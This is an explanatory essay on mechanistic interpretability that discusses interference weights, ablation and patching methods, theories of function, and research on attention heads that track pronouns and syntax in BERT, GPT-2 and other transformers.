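These studies infer that large weights can be irrelevant, but they don't measure how much each weight matters. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic measured this for a complete network in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in August 2026 on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads, residual vectors of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so its matrices can be multiplied together exactly.

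The neurons in its feed-forward layer are polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several unrelated functions. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a substitute, called a transcoder, that produces nearly the same output from 4,096 more specific features. They added the transcoder's remaining error back separately, so the rewritten network makes the same predictions as the original. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities for the next token. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Around 105 million of these are query-key weights, one for each head and each pair of tokens or positions.

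In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the network correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The other routes aren't much easier to understand. Attention contributes most to "ely", although the word is in capitals, and the feed-forward layer contributes most to "ATION", which would give the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" gets the highest overall score because every route scores it fairly high, while their scores for other tokens vary widely.

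### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To sort useful weights from useless ones, Turner and colleagues use two measures. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the network's output. In general, they define it as half the average variance of the changes the weight makes to the logits, weighted by the network's probabilities. This approximates how far the predictions would shift without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of one token, it simplifies to

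effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is the strength of the weight's source, such as 1 when "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the network gives the target token. Only w comes from the matrices. The average depends on the text and on everything else the network computes about it.

Suppose two weights have the same source. The first has a size of 2, but its target has a probability of 0.0001 when the source is present. The second has a size of 0.5, and its target has a probability of 0.3. Each time the source is present, the first contributes 0.0002 to the average and the second about 0.026, so the smaller weight has about 130 times the effect.

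Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when one ablates the weight, so a positive number means that the weight improves predictions. For the same kind of direct weight, the change at each position is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if the target is the next token

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), if it is not

The second line is negative for any positive weight whose source is present. Since "utions" is never the next token after "IN", removing that weight lowers the loss every time "IN" appears. The harm is small because the rest of the network makes "utions" very unlikely, which reduces the weight's effectiveness to about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were plausible endings in capitals.

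Large weights sometimes do show what a feature does. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, where they are useless or harmful. Someone who saw only the second feature's weights, without measurements on text, might well have misnamed it.

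Large weights can also cancel out. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that is active at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature does some kind of counting. But the feature also receives information about position through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant number. The direct weight from the line-break token itself is small. Negative weights from other kinds of white space matter more, because they stop the feature from becoming active on that white space when attention indicates that the text is code.

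Turner and colleagues then sampled 1,111 weights from the whole network and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens. They found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes. Effectiveness separated the two groups better than size did, but only among the most effective weights, which were all helpful. In each family, the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were still a mix of helpful and harmful.

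### How many weights are left?

If most virtual weights are interference, we might be able to delete them and interpret the rest. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. These are small changes, since the full network's loss is 3.38 nats. Removing weights by size raised the loss far more at every stage.

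But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, while the original network had 2.9 million parameters. Removing 99% brought the number down to roughly the original size but made the predictions much worse. The way of choosing weights is probably not the main problem either. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these averages could be due to chance, but even the statistically significant ones amount to tens of percent of all weights.

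Most helpful weights help very little, so a less strict standard could leave them out. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% for 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights, which is more than the number of original parameters. This figure is also optimistic because they measured helpfulness one weight at a time, and removing millions together could have other effects.

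So interference accounts for only part of the difficulty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the network would look simpler if it were described with better features. For example, if it treats many tokens alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, a single feature for that group could replace thousands of separate token weights. Their features are imperfect, and they think the four attention heads are probably polysemantic too. But interference weights exist regardless of the choice of features, because the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens directly. Other researchers train networks with few nonzero weights from the start.

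### Query-key weights

Turner and colleagues found that weights leading to internal parts of the network, including query-key weights, were generally less effective and less helpful than weights leading directly to the output. The two kinds of weights otherwise showed the same patterns, so a large query-key weight does not guarantee a useful connection either.

Their formula for the effectiveness of a query-key weight shows why such a weight is even harder to judge from the matrix than a weight to the output. Removing the weight changes one attention score, and softmax then redistributes attention over all the tokens. The effect on the logits is roughly the shift in attention multiplied by the difference between what this token contributes and what the head contributes on average, plus a term for effects that pass through the feed-forward layer. The shift depends on the scores of the other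 tokens, and the contributions depend on the value-output product.

In the trophy head, "trophy" and "suitcase" have the same value, so moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. A query-key weight that distinguished the two nouns would have no effect there, however large it was. If the value projection gave the two nouns different values, the same weight might have a large effect.

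Both measures are averages over particular text, and a weight that is useless on the training data can matter on other inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but say that this needs serious scrutiny. The statement "from a pronoun, this head gives nouns a high score" can be true of a query-key product even if the head contributes nothing of the kind on real text. Finding out what the head does contribute requires knowing which tokens occur together and what the rest of the network does with them.

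## What would it mean for a component to have a role, and how is the claim tested?

Suppose someone studies an attention head and concludes that it resolves pronouns. This could mean at least four things:

- Activity: the head does something distinctive when a pronoun occurs.
- Dependence: the network would handle pronouns differently without the head.
- Algorithm: the head carries out a particular step of the procedure by which the network handles pronouns, such as collecting candidate nouns.
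- History: training gave the head its weights because of what the head does with pronouns.

People often have evidence for one of these claims and draw a conclusion about another. The trophy head shows how much the claims can differ. Its query is nonzero only for "it", so by that measure the head is active only on pronouns. But it adds the most to the residual stream at "trophy", because the first token can attend only to itself. The head adds 1 there, compared with 0.91 at "it" and 0.5 at the comma. The head affects the output only if later layers use what it adds. As for the algorithm, the head picks out nouns but can't pick the right one, since "trophy" and "suitcase" get the same score. The claim about history is false, because nobody trained this head.

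A component's role is a short description of what it contributes to the network's computation and on which inputs. This definition is closest to the claim about the algorithm. It requires something in the network to depend on the component, but training need not have selected the component for that job.

### Hearts, mechanisms and query projections

Philosophers of biology have long argued about a similar question, which is why we call pumping blood the heart's function but not making a thumping noise, when the heart does both. In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins answers that a function is always relative to an explanation. A part functions as a pump in a system if it can pump there and a correct explanation of something the system can do relies on that ability. The heart's pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports oxygen, whereas its noise usually explains nothing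 we want to know. Cummins accepts that in an analysis of some psychological response to heartbeats, we could say that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

On this account, a claim about a head's role is incomplete until we know which ability of the network it helps to explain. Cummins also gives us a reason to distrust the phrase "resolves pronouns". He thinks an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts have simpler and different kinds of abilities than the whole, so that the way the parts are organised explains the rest. If we explain a network's ability to resolve pronouns by pointing to a head that resolves pronouns, we have at best located the ability. "Gives nouns a high score when the current token is a pronoun" is a better candidate because it is simpler and leaves part of the ability to be explained by the rest of the network.

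Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001) is more specific about organisation. A mechanism consists of entities and activities that together produce regular changes, and a part's role is how it fits into their arrangement in space and time. The order of the parts is therefore evidence about their roles. For example, a head in layer 3 cannot use a noun marker that layer 7 writes, even if its attention pattern suggests that it does.

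Craver also points out that we can describe what a heart does with more or less context. It contracts, expels blood, pumps blood through the circulatory system, and distributes oxygen and calories. Of these, it does only the first by itself. Similarly, a query projection by itself only produces queries, and any fuller description of its role has to mention W_K or the value-output product.

W_Q can have a role even though it depends on other parts, just as a heart has a role even though it needs blood and arteries. But we can tell where a heart ends and an artery begins, whereas how the computation is split between W_Q and W_K is partly arbitrary.

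Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this literature to neural networks and argue against assuming that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters most depends on what they are trying to do. This seems right, but once we have chosen a level and an ability to explain, whether a part contributes to that ability in the way we say is a factual question.

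### Does gradient descent select weights for what they do?

The main alternative is the selected effects theory, according to which a trait's function is the effect it was selected for in the past. According to Garson, who defends a version of it, when biologists say that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they are partly explaining why zebras have stripes. The theory also accounts for malfunction, because a trait can fail to do what it was selected for. If a head had the function of finding referents in this sense, attending to the wrong noun would be a malfunction rather than just another thing the head does.

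We can use different theories of function for different purposes. Millikan, whose 1984 book introduced the historical notion of "proper functions", considers it pointless to argue over which single analysis of function is correct, and treats Cummins's notion as useful too. But we still need to know whether the historical notion applies to trained weights.

There is a reasonable case that training selects weights much as natural selection selects traits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares weight configurations that reduce prediction error with biological traits that improve fitness, since both are more likely to persist. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) describes how this might work. The gradient increases the weights of features that correlate with the target but don't yet count for enough, so each step reinforces useful features, which can then be combined into more complicated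 ones. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), the random starting weights supply the variation that this process acts on.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) responds to the objection that natural selection needs a reproducing population, while training involves only one network. He argues that selection requires neither a population nor reproduction. His example is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Guessing all the letters at once, one combination per second, would take about 10²⁵ years, but if each correct letter stays in place once found, opening the lock takes about ten minutes. According to Arthur, cumulative selection requires random variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough continuity for improvements to build up. He argues that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of the training data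 at each step, meets all three conditions. States with a high loss produce large gradients and change quickly, while states near an optimum change slowly.

The gradient directs the variation, so it isn't purely random. Arthur compares this to selective breeding and thinks including biased searches does little harm, though he says he offers the example mostly to stimulate ideas.

A bigger problem is that his argument concerns the network's complete set of weights. Even if the whole set persisted because its loss was low, it doesn't follow that one head persisted because of what it does with pronouns. Garson's theory could in principle apply to smaller parts, but it requires selection among individuals of the same type that affect each other's access to a common resource. He uses this requirement to explain why the hardness of rocks on a beach has no function, although soft rocks erode and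 hard ones remain. One could argue that heads share a resource, because an error that one head has already corrected no longer produces a gradient for the others. But training doesn't eliminate any of the heads, whether or not they are useful.

The historical claim may be helped by the fact that gradient descent is directed. Cummins denied that natural selection explains why an organism has a given organ, because mutations occur regardless of what they will be good for. Gradient descent computes each change from its effect on the loss, so what a weight does can help explain why it has its value. But this explanation has limits. The gradient reflects a weight's effect at one moment, given all the other weights at the time, and a head may later do something else. Interference weights survive as by-products, like heart sounds. And the loss cannot explain why training produced one version of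 W_Q and not an equivalent one.

A claim about why a head formed needs evidence from training. For example, one could retrain the network on text without pronouns and see whether a similar head still forms. Removing the head from the finished network can't show why it formed, but it can help show what the head contributes now.

### What a strong claim requires

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give formulas for several conditions that a claim about a component should meet. Let M measure performance on some behaviour, such as how far the network prefers the right noun to the wrong one. Then

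necessity = 1 − M(without the component) / M(intact network)

sufficiency = M(with only the component active) / M(intact network)

specificity = |effect on this behaviour| / sum of |effects| on this and the control behaviours

To test whether a component is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with reference values, such as averages. A claim about the component's role should also hold for all the inputs it covers and let people predict what happens on new ones.

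A component can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, removing a head that marks where each sentence begins might lower performance by 0.6 on pronouns, 0.6 on verb agreement and 0.8 on punctuation. The network needs this head to resolve pronouns, but the head's specificity for them is only 0.3. Without the punctuation test, its specificity would be 0.5, so the result depends heavily on which control behaviours are tested. Another head that attends from "it" to the most recent noun could pass every test on sentences with one candidate noun, then fail on the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, which has two.

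Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, report a good example of specificity. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, some needing one rule and others a combination of rules. In a model with most of its weights held at zero, they identified components that the model used for the combined proofs but not for the corresponding single rules. Ablating these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs.

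*The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) argues that a functional part should be stable across contexts and that removing it should leave unrelated functions largely intact. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that any set of weights will meet these criteria, and the paper notes that several functions can depend on overlapping directions in a standard weight matrix.

### Ablation and compensation

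An ablation measures the difference between what a component does and what its replacement does, so the result depends on the replacement we choose. Suppose we want to remove the query of "it" in the trophy head. If we set the query to zero, the scores become equal and the head still gives "trophy" a third of its attention. If we replace it with the average query over the three tokens, (0.67, 0), the score for "trophy" is 1 and its share is 58%. If we average only over positions where the token is "it", nothing changes, and the query looks irrelevant to pronouns.

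*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that setting a head's output to zero can produce activations that never normally occur, and that replacing the output with its average reduces this risk. Averaging doesn't prevent later components from compensating for the missing head, which the paper also describes as a problem.

Suppose that the network prefers the right noun by 3 points, and that one head, the main head, contributes all 3. A later backup head looks for a noun only if the pronoun's vector doesn't already contain information about one. It therefore contributes nothing when the main head is working, but 2.5 points when the main head is missing.

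| What we remove | Preference for the right noun | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | – |
| main head | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| backup head | 3 | 0 |
| both heads | 0 | 1 |

Removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters much. The sufficiency test, which replaces everything except the head being tested, overstates the backup head's role. The main head correctly scores 1, but the backup head scores 0.83 even though it contributes nothing when the network is intact.

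Low necessity therefore doesn't refute a claim about a role. A person can lose a kidney and stay healthy, even though that kidney was filtering blood. Kadem and Zheng point out that the usual criteria for a faithful explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, and this is often false in neural networks.

One way around the problem is to remove components in groups. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a test system of 24 components that includes three redundant pairs. Removing one member of a pair does little, but removing both disables the function, so single ablations cannot reveal the pairs. We can also hold all later components at the values they had in the intact run, so that they cannot compensate for the removal. In the example, removing the main head would then cause the full 3-point drop.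 This measures the head's direct contribution, while ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs without it. Adversarial ablation is a stricter approach that searches for the most damaging removals of supposedly irrelevant parts.

### Activation patching and dormant pathways

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. We run the network on a source text and save an activation, such as the query at one position. Then we run the network on a base text, overwrite the query at the matching position with the saved one, and let the computation continue. If the output moves towards the source text's output, the query carried some information about how the two texts differ that affects the output.

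Suppose we give the trophy head the base text "trophy, it" and a source text with a second comma in place of "it". Patching in the second comma's query lowers the attention to "trophy" from 91% to 33%, so the query carries the information that the current token is "it". Now suppose the source text is "suitcase, it". The query of "it" is (2, 0) in both texts, so patching it changes nothing, which shows that the query doesn't carry information about what "it" refers to. A good patching experiment therefore needs to include both pairs of texts.

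The choice of source text affects real results too. Sheng and Fu discuss a much-studied task in which a language model must identify who receives something in a sentence. Different heads can look necessary depending on whether the source text swaps the two names or changes the sentence's template. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether this difference reflects the mechanism or just what each change leaves untouched.

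Patching becomes riskier when researchers replace only part of an activation. Since features are usually directions, it is natural to patch along one direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. For a direction v of length one, the patched activation is

h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] v

Consider an activation with two numbers. The first is 1 after a plural noun and −1 after a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but if it were nonzero, later layers would raise the score of "they" over "it" by four times its value. The pathway from the second number to these scores is therefore dormant, and the network actually chooses between "they" and "it" somewhere else. Let the base text have a singular noun and the source text a plural one.

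| What we patch | Activation afterwards | Change in "they" over "it" |
|---|---|---|
| first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction halfway between them | (0, 1) | 4 |

Patching along the diagonal direction makes the network prefer "they" by changing a number that could affect the output but never varies without the patch. The diagonal combines this number with a second one, which differs between the two texts but has no effect on the output. Because the second number differs, the texts differ along the diagonal, so patching along it also changes the first number. The result looks exactly as if we had found where the network stores whether the noun is singular or plural.

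One sign of this mistake is that patching one direction has a large effect while patching the whole activation has none. We can also check for it by splitting the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they ignore, then patching only the part they read. In the table's example, that part is the second number, and patching it does nothing.

I don't think the activation (0, 1) being unnatural is itself an objection to the patch. Any experiment that changes one variable and holds the others fixed may produce a combination that doesn't normally occur, and that is often what makes it informative. But I think the patch in our example is still misleading, because the network doesn't use the pathway at all. In a real network, a pathway could be nearly dormant. If the second number were 0.01 after plurals and −0.01 after singulars, the whole-activation patch would change the preference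 by 0.08, and the diagonal patch would change it by about 4. The direction would have a real connection to the noun's number, but the diagonal patch would exaggerate its importance by a factor of about fifty.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses patching to test a complete proposal about the algorithm a network implements. We write down the algorithm and its variables, say which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

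In "The chicken did not cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road. Our algorithm might collect the candidates "chicken" and "road", store one of them as the referent, and use it to answer a later question about what the problem was. To test whether the network does the same, we use the "tired" text as the base and the "wide" text as the source. If we change the algorithm's referent from "chicken" to "road", its answer changes to "road". We then run the network on the base text, replace the activation that is supposed to hold the referent with its value from the source text, and see whether the network's answer changes in the same way. We repeat this for many pairs of texts and for the other variables, and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

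We can rule out some proposed roles without running an experiment. The two texts are identical up to and including "it", so their activations up to that point are identical too, and patching them from one text into the other can't change the answer. If the model stores the referent anywhere, it must do so at a later token.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that trained networks often match an algorithm only after a translation, such as a rotation of their activations. This is expected, because a network can encode the same computation in many ways. But needing a translation makes the test less direct, and a search over rotations could find a direction like the diagonal one above. A successful match also doesn't rule out other algorithms that pass the same tests.

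Causal abstraction lets us describe errors without relying on training history. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if the pattern carries information about something, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent that thing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that when a network nearly matches an algorithm, the mismatches can count as misrepresentations that help explain wrong outputs. If our network stores "road" after reading "tired" and then answers "road", we can say which step went wrong.

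### Stability and new predictions

Researchers now put more emphasis on checking whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the experiment. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most important heads in an ordinary network with those in a network that had 75% of its weights held at zero. The two lists overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which set of components they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

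Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds and settings, comparing each ablation with removing an equal number of random components, and reporting failures. They also propose a score for how similar an intervention's effect is across paraphrases. The score is 0.9 if removing a head lowers performance by 2 points on one phrasing and by 1 on another, and 0.5 if the head matters for only one of the two. They acknowledge that thresholds for such scores can be arbitrary and that running all the tests takes a lot of resources.

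The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the network's behaviour on inputs they haven't seen. These inputs must be ones on which rival descriptions disagree. For example, a component might be described as attending from "it" to the subject, or from "it" to the most recent noun. Both descriptions predict attention to "trophy" in "The trophy broke because it". In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it", the first still predicts "trophy", but the second predicts "suitcase".

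## Do attention heads resolve pronouns or track syntax?

The first systematic searches for heads with grammatical roles came out in 2019 and mostly concerned BERT, a transformer Google had released the year before. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from the text on both sides. Its heads can attend in both directions, so the query of "it" can depend on the later words "was too big", which is impossible in a left-to-right model.

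### Attention maps in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT as a simple predictor of grammatical relations. For a given word, they took the other word the head attends to most as its prediction. They compared these predictions with linguists' annotations of newspaper sentences, and with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away. For each relation, they report the best head and the best fixed distance.

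| What the head should find | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| the noun, starting from its determiner (such as "the") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| the verb, starting from its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| the verb, starting from its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| the noun, starting from another noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| the grammatical parent of any word | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first two results are impressive, since nobody trained BERT on grammar. But the head for noun modifiers does no better than always picking the next word, and no single head is good at grammar in general. Clark and colleagues did much better by training a small program to combine the attention of all the heads with information about the words. It found the right parent for 77% of words.

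They also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. They counted a head as right if it attended most to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. The best head was right for 64% of pronouns. Picking the nearest other mention was right for only 29%, but a few hand-written rules about matching words, number, gender and person got 70%. This head links many pronouns to what they refer to, but it may well use cues as simple as those in the rules.

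*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) found much the same in the larger version of BERT. The model's best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for always picking the word at a fixed distance and 12.9% for a network with random weights. For adjectives, the best head beat the fixed-distance method by only about five points. Complete sentence parses built from a single head's attention were hardly better than linking every word to its neighbour.

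Even the specialised heads may do less than their names suggest. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports that a single head often captures only one subtype of a grammatical relation, so covering the whole relation takes several heads. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) shows a head in GPT-2 small that seems to perform coreference. After a sentence about a doctor asking a nurse a question, "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor". Either pronoun could refer to either person, so the head seems to match words by their stereotypical gender.

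### Does attention explain the output?

An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but the rest of the network may not use that information. Kadem and Zheng recount the resulting dispute. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused large failures. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded that an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it fits human intuitions, without being faithful to what the model does, and vice versa. Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT and found that most contributed little, and that the heads with the highest average attention weren't necessarily the ones that mattered.

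Clark and colleagues had already found a good example in the separator tokens that mark where a passage ends in every BERT input. In layers 6 to 10, these tokens receive more than half of all attention, yet the gradients show that changing the amount of attention to them would barely affect the output. The head for direct objects suggests why. In that head, objects attend to their verbs, but most words that aren't nouns attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues suspect that this is how a head does nothing when its function doesn't apply. The comma in the trophy head had no such token to attend to.

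Attention maps are still useful for coming up with hypotheses, which researchers can then test with ablation and patching.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for a behaviour that resembles tracking reference. They gave GPT-2 small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name, "Mary", 99.3% of the time, and the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues traced this preference back to a circuit, a set of components that together account for a behaviour. Theirs has 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

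1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the token right after it. They add information that the name is a repeat and about where it first occurred.
2. At the final "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information.
3. Later heads, called name movers, attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name.

The second step affects the third through the name movers' queries. To show this, Wang and colleagues replaced what the four heads add with what they add in a sentence about three unrelated people. Using a technique they call path patching, they made this change only along the direct route to the name movers' queries, so other heads couldn't carry the effect. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". On these sentences, the name movers' query projections therefore have the fairly specific job of turning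 a signal about the repeated name into queries that avoid that name.

The weights alone give some support for this connection. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the directions one of the four heads writes to overlap unusually strongly with the directions one name mover's query projection reads from. The overlap is the same for every equivalent version of W_Q, since they all read from the same directions.

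Wang and colleagues also tested the copying step. They passed a name through the product of each name mover's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and checked which tokens the result promoted. The name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit as a whole did well on some tests and badly on others. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The difference was as large as 3.09, nearly the whole original preference, so the circuit must leave out something important. Part of the reason is that backup heads took over when all the name movers were removed, so the preference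 fell by only 5%. They also didn't investigate the feedforward layers in detail.

The best evidence for the circuit is that Wang and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, and the model then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting the same sentence about John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Still, it shows that the heads don't identify indirect objects in general.

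Wang and colleagues had found that the signal about the repeated name mostly concerned its position, but didn't know what kind of position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They found three relevant features, all dependent on whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and". They then checked this without the autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with activations from other sentences. Activations from sentences with different names and extra filler text preserved 93% of the model's preference, provided the name stayed on the same side of "and". Activations from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and" preserved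 43%. The original description was right about which heads mattered and roughly what they did, but this detail would be hard to guess from attention maps.

### Gendered and plural pronouns

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. Two middle heads attend to the name and bring information about it to the word "is". Two late heads then attend to "is" and promote the right pronoun. An attention map of the late heads would suggest that they detect verbs, but they move information about a person. Feedforward layers matter more here than in the indirect-object task, which has no pronouns.

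Different search methods don't fully agree on which heads matter. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) used three methods to pick the ten most important heads for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, and four of one method's ten heads were on neither of the other lists. In the larger GPT-Neo-1.3B, *Observable Propagation* (2023) found three heads with a large influence on both subject pronouns, like "he", and object pronouns, like "him", as we would expect if the heads carry gender regardless of the pronoun's grammatical role. *Beyond Components* (2025) supports this at the finer level of singular directions. Replacing the activations along gender-linked directions with typical values for the opposite gender, and amplifying them, almost completely reversed a model's choices between "he" and "she".

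In these experiments, the model chooses a pronoun that fits a known person. Working out which of several people a pronoun refers to is harder. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) comes closer to this with sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, tends to continue with "them". If "sister" is replaced with "bike", the model should say "her" instead. Dang and colleagues patched activations from the bike version into the sister version and found two heads in layer 23 that strongly affect the choice. These heads attend from the last token to both Mary and her sister when the model predicts "them", and mainly to Mary in the bike version. A head in layer 17 attends to the whole phrase and seems to supply information about whether it forms a group.

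Dang and colleagues also found a head in layer 13 that behaves much like the pronoun head people imagine. It attends from "her" to Mary, from "he" to John, and from "them" to the whole phrase about Mary and her sister. It affects about 25% of the difference in probability. They suggest that it works as a map of which words refer to the same thing. But in this example gender alone is enough to match "he" and "her" to the right person, and the sentences all follow a few templates. They also aren't certain whether the circuit is unique to coreference.

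They found that patching the queries of the layer 23 heads had no effect on the prediction, while patching the heads' keys and values at "sister" lowered the probability of "them" a lot. As in the earlier patching example with "trophy" and "suitcase", this shows only that the query at the last token contains little information about the difference between a sister and a bike, not that W_Q is irrelevant. In the indirect-object circuit, the query does carry the information that decides between the names. Two heads can therefore both attend to the right person even though W_Q and W_K contribute quite differently in each.

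### Subject-verb agreement

Verb agreement is a cleaner test of whether heads track syntax, because a verb must agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, "are" agrees with "keys".

The strongest evidence comes from a very small model. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on template sentences. In three training runs, blocking the second layer's attention between subject and verb reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. But the two heads didn't have the same roles in every run. In a fourth, some information about the subject passed through the first layer, so blocking the same connection wasn't enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

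Larger models spread this task across more components. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) found a basic circuit of twelve heads. Some attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject, but others spread their attention over all the earlier words or attend mostly to their own position. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studied English and Spanish and found a head that writes the subject's number along a single direction, which later neurons use to promote the right verb form. Another head attends to the subject noun, as expected. The first head has a clear role but attends broadly to the context, so a search for heads that attend from verbs to subjects would probably have missed it.

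*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes agreement in terms of features in early layers that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and features in later layers that promote matching verbs. Attention moves the information to where it is used. On this account, "tracks syntax" describes the combination better than it describes any one head. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) interprets the heads it finds by patching only as helping the model predict the right verb form, which doesn't always mean that they represent the grammatical contrast.

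### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with BERT's training to test whether the model needed its syntactic heads to learn grammar, a question that experiments on finished networks can't answer.

The researchers first trained BERT normally and measured how well its most specialised heads matched grammatical relations. The match improved abruptly, while the loss fell steeply. The model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only after this improvement. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, though both could have depended on something else.

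To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

The extra term includes the highest attention weight between each pair of related words. A positive λ therefore discourages every head from linking such words, and a negative λ encourages such links. With a positive λ throughout training, the heads never became syntactic, and the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities and ended up worse at predicting words. A negative λ helped early in training but made the model worse later on.

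This is good evidence that BERT needs attention between grammatically related words to learn grammar. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the penalty applied to all of them at once. The penalty also blocked the most direct way of passing information between a verb and its object, regardless of how a head would have used that information. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how syntactic the attention was and how well the model performed among ordinary training runs with different random seeds.

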